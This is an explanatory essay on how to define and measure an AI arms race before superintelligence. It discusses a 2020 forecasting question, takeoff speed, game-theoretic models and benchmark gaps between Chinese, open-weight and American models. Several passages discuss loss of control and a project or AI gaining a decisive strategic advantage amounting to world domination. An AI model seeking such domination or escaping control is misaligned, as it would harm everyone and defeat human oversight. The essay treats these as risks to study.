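# How to define, measure and forecast an AI arms race before superintelligence

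## What an AI arms race is and where the forecasting question comes from

An AI arms race is a competition in which companies or countries try to be the first to build the most advanced artificial intelligence. The phrase comes from military rivalry between states, but it fits AI only loosely because most of the competitors are private firms and their product is general-purpose software, which can be used to write a program or plan a military strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also points out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so rivals can disagree about who is ahead.

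Some writers use the phrase more narrowly, for a contest over autonomous weapons and other military AI. Rendall and colleagues complain that scholars of international relations have given almost all their attention to such "narrow" AI, meaning systems confined to particular domains. They worry about the race to build systems without those limits, and they see three dangers in it. A country could lose the race, the fear of losing could start a war, or people could lose control of the machines, whoever built them. The first two dangers are as old as arms races, but the third is new.

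For years, people argued loosely about whether such a race would happen. On 21 November 2020, two users of LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, turned the issue into a forecasting question. A forecasting question is a statement definite enough that people can put a probability on it and later find out whether it came true.

### AGI, superintelligence, projects and leads

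Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do more or less the whole range of human mental work. The 2020 definition describes one unified system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. It comes, with small changes, from *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019), which maps disagreements among people who study AI risk. "Any human" includes the best tax lawyer and the best chip designer, so a system that did everything as well as a typical office worker would fall short. Cottier and Shah also took seriously the possibility that very broad ability will come from a collection of separate, specialised AI services, and it is not obvious that such a collection would count as "unified". Rendall and colleagues require "most" cognitive tasks rather than "almost all", and note that a few people believe AGI has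 already arrived.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be "as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice". In the usual account, AGI would lead to superintelligence by taking over AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build a better one, which then does the same job faster. Researchers call the runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion, and the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence the takeoff. Nobody knows whether takeoff would last weeks or decades, and much of the argument about racing depends on its length.

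A project is an organisation or country that builds the most advanced AI under single control. A company with thousands of engineers is one project, and two companies that put their work under common control would also be one project. The cutting edge, or frontier, is the highest AI capability anyone has reached by a given date, together with the projects close enough to that level to count as part of the frontier.

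Forecasters usually express the distance between projects as time. If one project's system can do something in January and a rival's can do it in July, the gap is six months. The gap between the first and second projects is called the lead. The atomic bomb provides a historical comparison. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, but still needed four more years to build its own bomb (Kokotajlo, 2019).

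### The question of November 2020

One author worked at the research organisation Ought and posted as Amandango, and the other, Ben Pace, helps to run LessWrong. Ought and LessWrong had just launched a small tool for putting predictions inside a post. Readers answer by clicking on a bar that runs from 1% to 99%. Each answer appears under the reader's name to anyone who hovers over it, and the reader can later change or withdraw it. Ought hoped the tool would push writers to think more concretely about their claims. But in the comments on the launch, one user reported being heavily anchored by the answers already on display.

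Amandango and Pace asked, among their questions on safety, whether there would be an "arms race dynamic" in the lead-up to AGI. By their test, the answer is yes if, two years before anyone builds superintelligent AGI, at least two "companies/projects/countries at the cutting edge" are "within 2 years of each others' technology" and are "competing and not collaborating".

Suppose the first superintelligent system starts running in June 2034. The question is then whether an arms race was under way two years earlier, in June 2032. There was a race if two firms led the field, the second about eight months behind the first, and each was trying to beat the other. There was no race if the leader was three years ahead of everyone else, however hard the others were working to catch up. There was also no race if the two leading firms had joined forces and nobody else was within two years of them.

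This is a rather specific definition of an arms race. It requires no weapons or governments, and two very careful firms could meet it as easily as two reckless ones. The nuclear arms race would not meet it if judged by the first bombs alone, since the Soviet bomb came four years after the American one. Several of the definition's terms are also vague, especially "cutting edge" and "collaborating". The test identifies close rivalry shortly before superintelligence, and the questions asked alongside it show why that rivalry was of interest.

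There were more than a dozen such questions. One was whether AGI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as human extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Another was whether it would do so if everyone then working on AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to do reliably what its overseers intend) stopped at once. A third was whether a single AGI, or a single project, would achieve a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological and other superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. Others were whether most AGI researchers would share the safety community's concerns by 2030, and whether AGI would come from the methods of the time or need new insights on the scale of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI.

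To measure the speed of takeoff, they borrowed a question from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Will the world economy double in size over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year? If so, takeoff is fairly gradual, with some extraordinary years of warning; otherwise it is abrupt. They first wrote of GDP *growth* doubling, and a reader objected that growth doubles whenever it goes from 0.5% a year to 1%, as it can in an ordinary recovery. They had meant GDP itself, so they added corrected questions beside the old ones, on which people had already voted.

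### Why the race question bears on the others

A project gains a decisive strategic advantage if it gets far enough ahead of the others, and a faster takeoff widens the gap. Bostrom made this argument in his book *Superintelligence*, and Katja Grace summarised it for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In the historical cases Bostrom considered, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A project with a six-month lead would have close rivals throughout a ten-year takeoff, but it would finish a six-week takeoff before the second project began. Even a rival that had begun could still be far weaker when the leader reached superintelligence, because much of the progress in an accelerating process comes at the very end.

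Christiano, in a guest note to Grace's summary, doubted that this would happen. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts the revenue of the AI company Anthropic at a rate of $81 billion a year. By the same arithmetic, a team with a budget of that size would need a much smaller, though still enormous, increase of a little over a hundredfold.

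Kokotajlo challenged the reassuring view on different grounds. He accepted Christiano's picture of the future, roughly the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, but argued that one project might still pull ahead. He claimed that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it stood thirty years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At ten to a hundred times the speed, a project would need a lead of between about four months and three years.

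A project could build up such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use what others publish plus its own unpublished discoveries, so the project with the most unpublished discoveries is ahead of each of the others, even if together they discover more. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would end up able to take a decisive advantage at 30% or more. He acknowledged that he was arguing from historical analogy. The argument's weak point is that it depends on projects keeping their discoveries secret, and England tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad. He answers that whole economies leak far more than AI projects do, which is plausible, though he admitted he was not very confident about how leaks and spying would develop.

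The 2020 question uses a two-year window, but by Kokotajlo's numbers, how much a two-year lead matters depends on the speed of takeoff. If progress is ten times the industrial pace, a project two years behind can still compete. At a hundred times the industrial pace it can't, and two projects could meet every condition for a race while one already had the means to dominate the other. A yes to the race question is therefore decent evidence against a lone winner only if takeoff is slow.

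Takeoff speed also affects the chance of catastrophe, since, as Cottier and Shah observed, a sudden leap in capability leaves less opportunity to correct course. The question set had this connection built in. It included the probability of catastrophe given a gradual takeoff and, separately, given an abrupt one, and a reader pointed out that these answers cannot vary freely:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | gradual) × P(gradual) + P(catastrophe | abrupt) × P(abrupt)

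The same reader's gut estimate of the chance of catastrophe in the abrupt case was 41%, but the reader's other three answers implied nearly 48%. There was no such pair of questions for comparing the chance of catastrophe with and without a race, so anyone who answered both the race question and the catastrophe question had to work out how the two were connected.

Most people reasoned as follows. Suppose several teams believe that whoever finishes first will gain enormously. Testing a system and repairing its faults takes staff and months, so a team that does this may lose first place to one that does not. The winner gets the gains, but an accident with a very powerful system would harm everyone, including the careful teams. According to LessWrong's wiki, this mismatch "creates an incentive to sacrifice safety for speed". *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described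 the result as a ratchet: each team trims its precautions slightly, the others respond by trimming theirs, and this continues until nobody gains from trimming further, possibly at a point of very high danger. Rendall and colleagues add that a race leaves less time for alignment research and makes it harder for the rivals to cooperate on it. Even a team that understands all of this may cut its precautions if it expects the others to.

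As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest models, and many Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, are behind them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, similarly contrasts three American "frontier champions" with "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. Parekh narrows the field to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House's AI task force met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China, as a country, is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

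## Writing a definition that can be tested

Whether China is racing the United States depends partly on what counts as racing, and keeping the word vague is politically useful. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and argued that America should out-innovate China and spare its developers European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats such talk as a political tool that limits what lawmakers will regulate at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which of them matter, that a clever selection can support any story. To guard against this, a definition should specify its test before anyone looks at the numbers.

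### The four clauses of the 2020 question

The 2020 definition is roughly testable. It has four clauses: a reference date two years before superintelligence, at least two projects at the cutting edge, a gap of at most two years between them, and a requirement that they be "competing and not collaborating".

The answer depends on conditions two years before superintelligence first exists, so nobody can know the reference date until superintelligence arrives. Observers in June 2032 might establish beyond doubt that two firms are eight months apart and trying to beat each other. They still wouldn't know whether this was the race in question, because June 2032 is the reference date only if superintelligence first exists in June 2034.

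People can apply the clause "before superintelligence" only with hindsight, because they may not be able to tell when it is close. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes a possible "runway", a stage at which the remaining problems are so well defined that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could reach AGI within a few years. But Levin and Maas warn that governments may wrongly believe they are on it. DARPA, the American military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing what people would now call AGI, and badly misjudged how close it was. There may also be no runway, if the last step is a single unexpected discovery, and then people would have no proof that AGI was close until it arrived. Somebody therefore has to keep good records every year, since any year might later prove to be the decisive one.

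A calendar date, such as 1 January 2030, would guarantee an answer on schedule, but it might fall long before or after the dangerous period. Another option is to count back from AGI. The 2020 question is headed "in the lead-up to AGI", but its test counts back two years from *superintelligent* AGI, which could arrive long after AGI. If takeoff lasts six weeks, the reference date falls nearly two years before AGI. If takeoff lasts ten years, it falls eight years *after* AGI, when the lead-up is long over. A single date also makes the answer depend on small differences in timing, since two rivals who merge would produce a no if they merged a week before it and a yes if they merged a week after. A window, such as "at any time in the three years before superintelligence", would count the rivals in both cases, though it would also make a yes easier to reach. If nobody ever builds superintelligence,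 a question that counts back from it never gets an answer.

The clause on numbers mixes three units in "companies/projects/countries". The United States has three leading developers, so it could hold a race by itself if we count companies, but it is only one entrant if we count countries, and whether there is a race then depends on China. Read literally, the slashes allow either count, so enough entrants of any one kind would satisfy the clause. Counting only projects, meaning work under one direction, is cleaner. A country is then a project if its government runs the work, and otherwise it is only where several projects are located.

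The definition also needs the phrase "at the cutting edge." Without it, two firms that trailed the leader by five years but competed with each other would count as a race. A project could count as at the cutting edge if it is no more than two years behind the leader. Any two such projects are then within two years of each other, so the gap clause needs no separate check.

Anyone measuring the gap has to decide whether "technology" means released products or a developer's internal models, and how to convert a difference in ability into months, which is a subject of its own. The size of the window is also a choice. If the worry is that a leader will skip tests for fear of being overtaken, a rival matters only if it could catch up while the leader tests. If thorough testing takes six months, a rival four months behind is a serious threat and one twenty months behind hardly is, at least as long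 as progress stays steady. By that standard, a two-year window is generous, and the definition will count as races some rivalries that put little pressure on the leader to skip tests.

The conduct clause requires that the projects compete and that they not collaborate. Two projects unaware of each other meet only the second condition, so they are not in a race. Real firms often compete and collaborate at once, selling against each other while sharing some safety work. Amandango and Pace don't say how much collaboration rules out a race. If any amount does, one joint paper is enough, but if it takes a full merger, two firms under a strict treaty with inspectors are still racing. This clause is the most likely of the four to decide the answer, because a gap of eight months is well inside the window however one measures it, while the same facts could be judged as collaborating or not.

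### One pair is enough

The clauses apply to pairs of projects. There is a race on a given date if at least one pair is at the cutting edge, close together, competing and not collaborating. Ruling out a race requires every pair to fail at least one clause.

With n projects there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two projects make one pair, three make three, and six make fifteen. Suppose five of six developers sign an agreement that everyone accepts as collaboration. The agreement covers the ten pairs among the signatories but not the five pairs that include the sixth developer. If that developer competes with even one signatory, the definition is still met, because one competing pair is enough. The same problem arises if the six developers form two collaborating blocs of three. Each bloc covers its own three pairs, which leaves the nine pairs between the blocs uncovered.

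Under this definition, separate deals are therefore a poor way to prevent a race. If each of the fifteen pairs independently had a 90% chance of collaborating, the chance that all of them would is 0.9^15, or about 21%. Real pairs aren't independent, because a single law or treaty can cover all fifteen, and one party's withdrawal can remove five of them. To prevent a race, an agreement must include every party.

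Counting arms races by pairs of rivals has an old precedent. *Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) calls a "general" arms race among many powers a fallacy. It argues that such a build-up is either no race, because the powers are not reacting to each other, or the sum of several two-sided rivalries. Huntington lists thirteen races since 1840, each with two sides, though a side can be a coalition, as when England built ships against France and Russia together. The argument applies only partly to companies. Huntington's states armed because of particular grievances against particular neighbours, whereas a firm in a crowded market may hurry because of its competitors in general. For companies, counting pairs is therefore more a way to record races than a description of what motivates them.

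### Definitions by aim and by behaviour

Many people define a race by what the racers want. LessWrong's wiki defines an AI arms race as a situation in which several parties are trying to be the first to develop machine intelligence, and EA Forum's *AI race* has nearly the same wording. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give a more exact definition in *Against racing to AGI*, where an actor races if its decisions about frontier AI are driven primarily by the goal of speeding up its own development to reach AGI before others. They add that a race needs a finish, which for AI they take to be a decisive strategic advantage. Countries compete over the size of their economies, but they aren't in a GDP race, because no country ever reaches a point where it has won.

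Researchers can apply such a definition before superintelligence exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum applied theirs in July 2025 and concluded that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between rival labs and countries, and developers let anyone download many of the leading models. These facts are decent evidence about governments but much weaker evidence about companies. Companies hire each other's researchers because they are rivals, and a company that is behind may give its model away to reduce the leader's sales.

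Motives are also hard to establish. The head of an AI company may want to be first, to get rich and to cure cancer, and no one can tell which of these "primarily" drives the work. The definition ignores how far behind a project is, so a hopeless project ten years behind counts as racing just as the leader does.

Scholars of military arms races have mostly focused on behaviour. Huntington defines an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in arms by two sides, driven by conflicting purposes or mutual fear, in which each side's build-up responds to the other's. Many build-ups don't meet this definition. For example, the United States expanded its navy in the 1880s and 1890s, but apparently not in response to any other power.

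Michael Wallace gave the term "arms race" a numerical threshold in 1979, according to Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Military spending normally grew by 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, it grew by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%, in two or more countries at once, because of their rivalry rather than domestic pressures. Scharre, who studies military technology, found nothing like this in AI. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described the contest between America and China as a competition over who can adopt the technology.

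But Wallace measured growth, while 0.7% is a share of military spending. An AI budget could double every year and remain a small share for some time. Scharre also leaves out private investment, which he says is most of the total, because most of it does not go into weapons. That is reasonable for an arms race, but anyone interested in superintelligence has to include it.

For AI developers, the behavioural test is whether each speeds up because the other does. One could check whether a company brings forward a launch, or buys more computing power, soon after a rival's announcement. This kind of definition is attractive because the evidence is public and arrives continuously, but it is hard to tell reaction from coincidence. Two firms may both accelerate because chips got cheaper or customers became more eager, in which case their build-ups are separate, like the American navy's.

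Even if this test shows no arms race, military AI may still pose real risks. Scharre himself thinks so, and one of his examples involves no foreign rival. The V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, was late and short of money. Under pressure to keep to its schedule and meet a funding deadline, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. The same effect later caused a crash that killed nineteen people.

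### When being first really pays

People can race hard even when hurrying does them no good. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares this to a room full of chess champions playing fiercely. It looks like a chess tournament, but if all the prizes are for checkers, it isn't one in the sense that matters, and the players have made a mistake. Likewise, the fact that many people are building AI very fast doesn't mean that going fast is in their interest.

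Her second image is of cities racing to haul wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. No one has checked whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The question is whether a neighbouring city's horse is a good enough reason to bring a bigger one into your own. Grace similarly argued in a 2023 essay for TIME that, while someone can win a classic arms race, the winner of an AI race may be the AI.

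The distinction matters because people use the race to argue that they must move fast even if it greatly harms others, and that seeking an agreement is pointless because the other side will never give up such a prize. Both arguments depend on the incentives, so showing that everyone is moving fast supports neither.

Under a definition by incentive, there is a race if going fast is each side's best move. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Papenhausen (2026) works out when this is true for two equally matched sides that each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. Let q be the chance that the winner fails to control its system. Winning safely is worth W, losing to a rival who keeps control is worth L, disaster is worth D (a large negative number), and both sides get 0 if neither builds.

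If the other side pauses, building is worth (1 − q)W + qD, and pausing is worth 0. So building pays only if

q < W / (W + |D|)

If the other side builds, building too gives an even chance of winning and is worth (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD on average. Not building is worth (1 − q)L + qD. The difference, (1 − q)(W − L)/2, is always positive, so the best response is to build too.

Below the threshold, each side does best to build whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if they had both held back. Above the threshold, the situation is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to build if the other builds and to pause if the other pauses. A mutual pause is then stable if each trusts the other to keep to it. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine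 times as bad.

L, the harm from losing, does not appear in the threshold, so in this model the fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Most talk of an AI race is about that fear. It still makes a pause harder to arrange, because trusting the wrong partner becomes more harmful. The model's weak point is that its result depends on the values people put in. One reader replied that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning enormously, which pushes the threshold back up. Both sides also have to believe that q is high, and two well-informed judges could apply a definition that depends on those beliefs for years without agreeing.

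The size of the gap between rivals also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states of unequal ability. Mutual racing is most often the only stable outcome when the two are nearly level and do not greatly fear losing control. When the gap is wide, the leader may do best to pause, while the weaker state, seeing a small chance to overtake, does best to race. The 2020 definition's requirement that rivals be close therefore captures something about incentives, but the definition omits how bad each side thinks a disaster would be, which strongly affects the outcome in the model.

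### Races against an imagined rival

A country can also race against a rival that isn't racing. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives the Manhattan Project as one example. The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. Then, fearing that Hitler would get the bomb first, he urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic programme. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of America's GDP. But Germany had decided against a serious effort in June 1942, because a bomb would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed elsewhere. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from the project after learning, in late 1944, that there was no German programme to deter.

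In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks at the research institute RAND on the threat of a Soviet missile attack. According to secret American estimates, the Soviet Union would deploy several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about forty American ones, but the United States continued its build-up.

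Belfield adds that the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed that America would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. President Nixon had in fact shut down the American programme.

Readers raised two objections. The first was that Belfield was judging with hindsight, because in 1939 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb and starting the project was the right decision given what people knew. Belfield agrees that it arguably was. The second was that he had picked cases to fit, since American officials also made the opposite mistake when they expected the Soviets to need ten years for a bomb that took them four. Belfield replied that he meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to claim that false races are the usual kind. That seems the right way to read the cases, which don't show how often people imagine a rival. They do show that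 experts with access to secret intelligence can do so for years, and that finding out the truth may not stop them.

By the 2020 test, there was no race in 1943, because Germany had no atomic bomb project anywhere near the American one. But the Americans hurried as if there were. Anyone worried that developers will cut corners therefore needs a separate question about whether developers believe they are in a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that an imagined race can also become a real one, since a country that speeds up may persuade its rival to start competing.

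### The objection that most technologies are not races

All of these definitions assume that an AI race is possible. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that the word "race" fits most technologies. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich but did not put his descendants in control of the world, and every developed country now has it. Cars and computers followed the same pattern. Nuclear weapons were different because a country without them had only ordinary bombs, whereas America's rivals could answer its stealth bomber with a slightly worse plane. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, so a project two years behind would have somewhat worse AI.

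He allows one exception, a takeoff so fast that a rival with a six-month lead develops fusion power and starships overnight. But he expects that anyone who started such a takeoff would lose control of it, because they would have no chance to correct the system between stages. He uses this to argue against people who want to hurry and also dismiss safety, since nobody needs to win if AI is an ordinary technology, and safety matters too much to skip if AI is the kind of technology where winning matters.

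One reader answered that a temporary lead can matter a lot if it coincides with a war, and gave cars as an example. America led the car industry from about 1900 until the 1960s, a period that included both world wars, and in the second the German army still depended heavily on horses. Others pointed out that better car designs would not have fixed Germany's shortage of oil and factories. Kokotajlo's argument that a lead of months or a few years could be decisive is a stronger reply, because it requires rapid progress but not an overnight leap in technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take a position in between, arguing that domination might require being fifteen levels of capability ahead rather than one, in which case a small lead would not be decisive.

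Alexander's objection mainly weakens the claim that being first is an advantage. It doesn't undermine the other definitions, because firms can skip their tests while competing for a worthless prize. This is a good reason to ask about conduct and incentives separately.

### Five cases

The table applies each kind of definition to five situations, assuming that superintelligence arrives two years later, so that the reference date is right. In the third, joint safety research lowers q if it works, and in Papenhausen's model a low enough q turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, so the race becomes safer but harder to stop. In the fourth, a merger of three American developers facing one Chinese project would cut the number of pairs from six to one, which is still enough to count as a race.

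| Situation | 2020 test | By aim | By behaviour | By incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone leader, three years ahead | No: the gap is too wide | Yes, if the others still hope to be first | Only if the leader speeds up because of its pursuers | Probably not: the leader can afford to slow down |
| Two close rivals under a binding speed limit | Unclear: depends on whether the limit counts as collaboration | Yes, if each still mainly wants to be first | No, while the limit holds | No, if breaking the limit costs more than winning is worth |
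| Two close rivals with joint safety research only | Yes, unless any collaboration at all rules out a race | Yes, if both want to be first | Yes, if each speeds up in response to the other | Depends on q; successful research makes a yes likelier |
| One merged US project against a Chinese one | Yes, if they are within two years and competing | Yes, if China is also trying to be first, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 | Yes, if each speeds up in response to the other | Depends on q and on how bad each government thinks a disaster would be |
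| A race against an imagined rival | No: there is no second project | No for LessWrong, which requires several parties; yes for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who judge each actor separately | No: only one side is speeding up | No: the project would finish first at any speed |

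## Measuring the gap between projects

The 2020 definition sets its limit in years, but tests of AI models produce scores, so applying the definition means converting a difference in scores into a length of time. Several reasonable ways of doing this put China from about six weeks to eleven months behind the United States in the summer of 2026.

### One score from many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model can lead on one benchmark and trail on another, and developers choose which results to publish. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) objected in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that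 these benchmarks included almost no serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored lower than a model OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, reduces this problem by combining dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, builds it with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope a, and together they predict the model's score:

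predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases, and so how well the benchmark separates models of similar ability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and a model at 158 should score 69%.

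Epoch AI starts with only the benchmark scores, so a computer estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, adjusting them until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Nobody has to decide how much each benchmark counts, and two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. A model normally needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an overall score.

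The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126. The best available score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024, then by about 15 points a year (90% confidence interval 13 to 18) until the end of 2025. Epoch AI is confident that the index tracks a single underlying factor, but concedes that it is hard to say what that factor is.

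### From points to months

The time gap between two projects can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

Even the backward-looking gap is awkward to read, because companies release models every few weeks or months and a follower's score rarely equals any earlier model's score. scaling01 describes three solutions:

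- **The next model above.** Count from the release of the leading model that scores just above the follower. This makes the gap too short, because the follower has not reached that model yet.
- **The next model below.** Count from the release of the leading model that scores just below. This makes the gap too long, because the follower has already passed it.
- **Trend lines.** Fit a line through each side's best scores over time and measure the distance between the lines in months. This smooths out the accidents of release dates and also shows whether the gap is growing, but it hides any recent break in the trend.

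Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, had an ECI of 155.5 by scaling01's calculation. That score is between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The gap is 5.3 months measured from GPT-5.3 Codex and 4.4 months measured from GPT-5.4 Pro. Comparing the trend lines gives 6.1 months, which may overstate Kimi K3's lag because that method ignores how far a model scores above its own country's trend.

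The forward-looking gap was much longer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI at about 161. The trend line for Chinese models reaches that score in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement, with a 90% interval of roughly nine to fourteen months.

The estimated gap depends as much on the choice of index as on the method. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a rival index that gives more than half its weight to agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) and short programming problems. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general ability. That preference seems reasonable if the aim is to predict who will build superintelligence, but someone worried about AI that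 writes better AI might want to give programming extra weight.

### How 8 points became four months

Many of the published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone can download and run it. Closed models run only on computers that the developer controls or approves. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this comparison also roughly compares the two countries.

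In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points since January, and by an average of four months. These two numbers don't seem to fit together. If the frontier rises by about 15.5 points a year, then 8 points should take

8 / 15.5 × 12 ≈ 6.2 months

Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark results and refits the index many times, getting slightly different scores each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the fits, so a model that scores lower in 94 fits out of 100 can still count as having caught up.

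Epoch AI also tried a stricter rule, under which the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. This gave an average gap of six months, almost exactly what the division predicts. The lenient rule can count an open-weight model as caught up while it is still two or three points behind, and gaining those points takes about two months.

On 28 May 2026, for example, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6. The frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so the gap by the strict rule was 191 days, or 6.3 months. If the lenient rule counts Kimi K2.6 as level with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, the gap shrinks to 112 days, or 3.7 months, because the frontier did not move beyond GPT-5.2 Pro until 5 February 2026. A difference of under three points changes the gap this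 much because the frontier moves in steps, and each extra model the follower is allowed to match takes weeks off the gap.

Both rules are valid. The lenient rule identifies the latest frontier model that the follower might plausibly have matched, while the strict rule identifies the latest one it probably has matched. Comparing a figure from one rule with a figure from the other therefore can't show a trend.

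### The gaps people have measured

| Comparison | Period or date | Gap | How the follower counts as level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Within one ECI point |
| Open-weight behind closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average | No statistically significant difference in ECI |
| Open-weight behind closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the strict rule | Ahead in at least 5% of fits |
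| Kimi K3 behind American models | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 by trend lines | Dates of the neighbouring models |
| Open-weight behind closed models, cyberattack skills | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Similar results on a British government body's tests |
| Open-weight behind closed models, visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months | Scores on a furniture-assembly test |
| Open-weight behind closed models, cyberattack skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Score on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity |

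The first row comes from Epoch AI, which found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. The average of seven months is twice the open-weight average in the second row, even though the Chinese and open-weight groups overlap heavily. This is partly because the two rows measure the gap by different rules, and partly because the open-weight group includes American models. According to Epoch AI, one of these, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, was level with the best closed model for a time, which briefly closed the open-weight gap while the Chinese gap remained.

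The increase in open-weight models' lag between the second and third rows, from 3.5 months to four, could easily be noise, because the earlier figure has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared several generations of models on cybersecurity. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and had them attack simulated computer networks. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai. On the short tasks, it matched closed models from four months earlier. On one simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than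 tasks, but the longer gap was on the harder and more realistic work. AISI's internal tests in 2025 had shown gaps of six to ten months.

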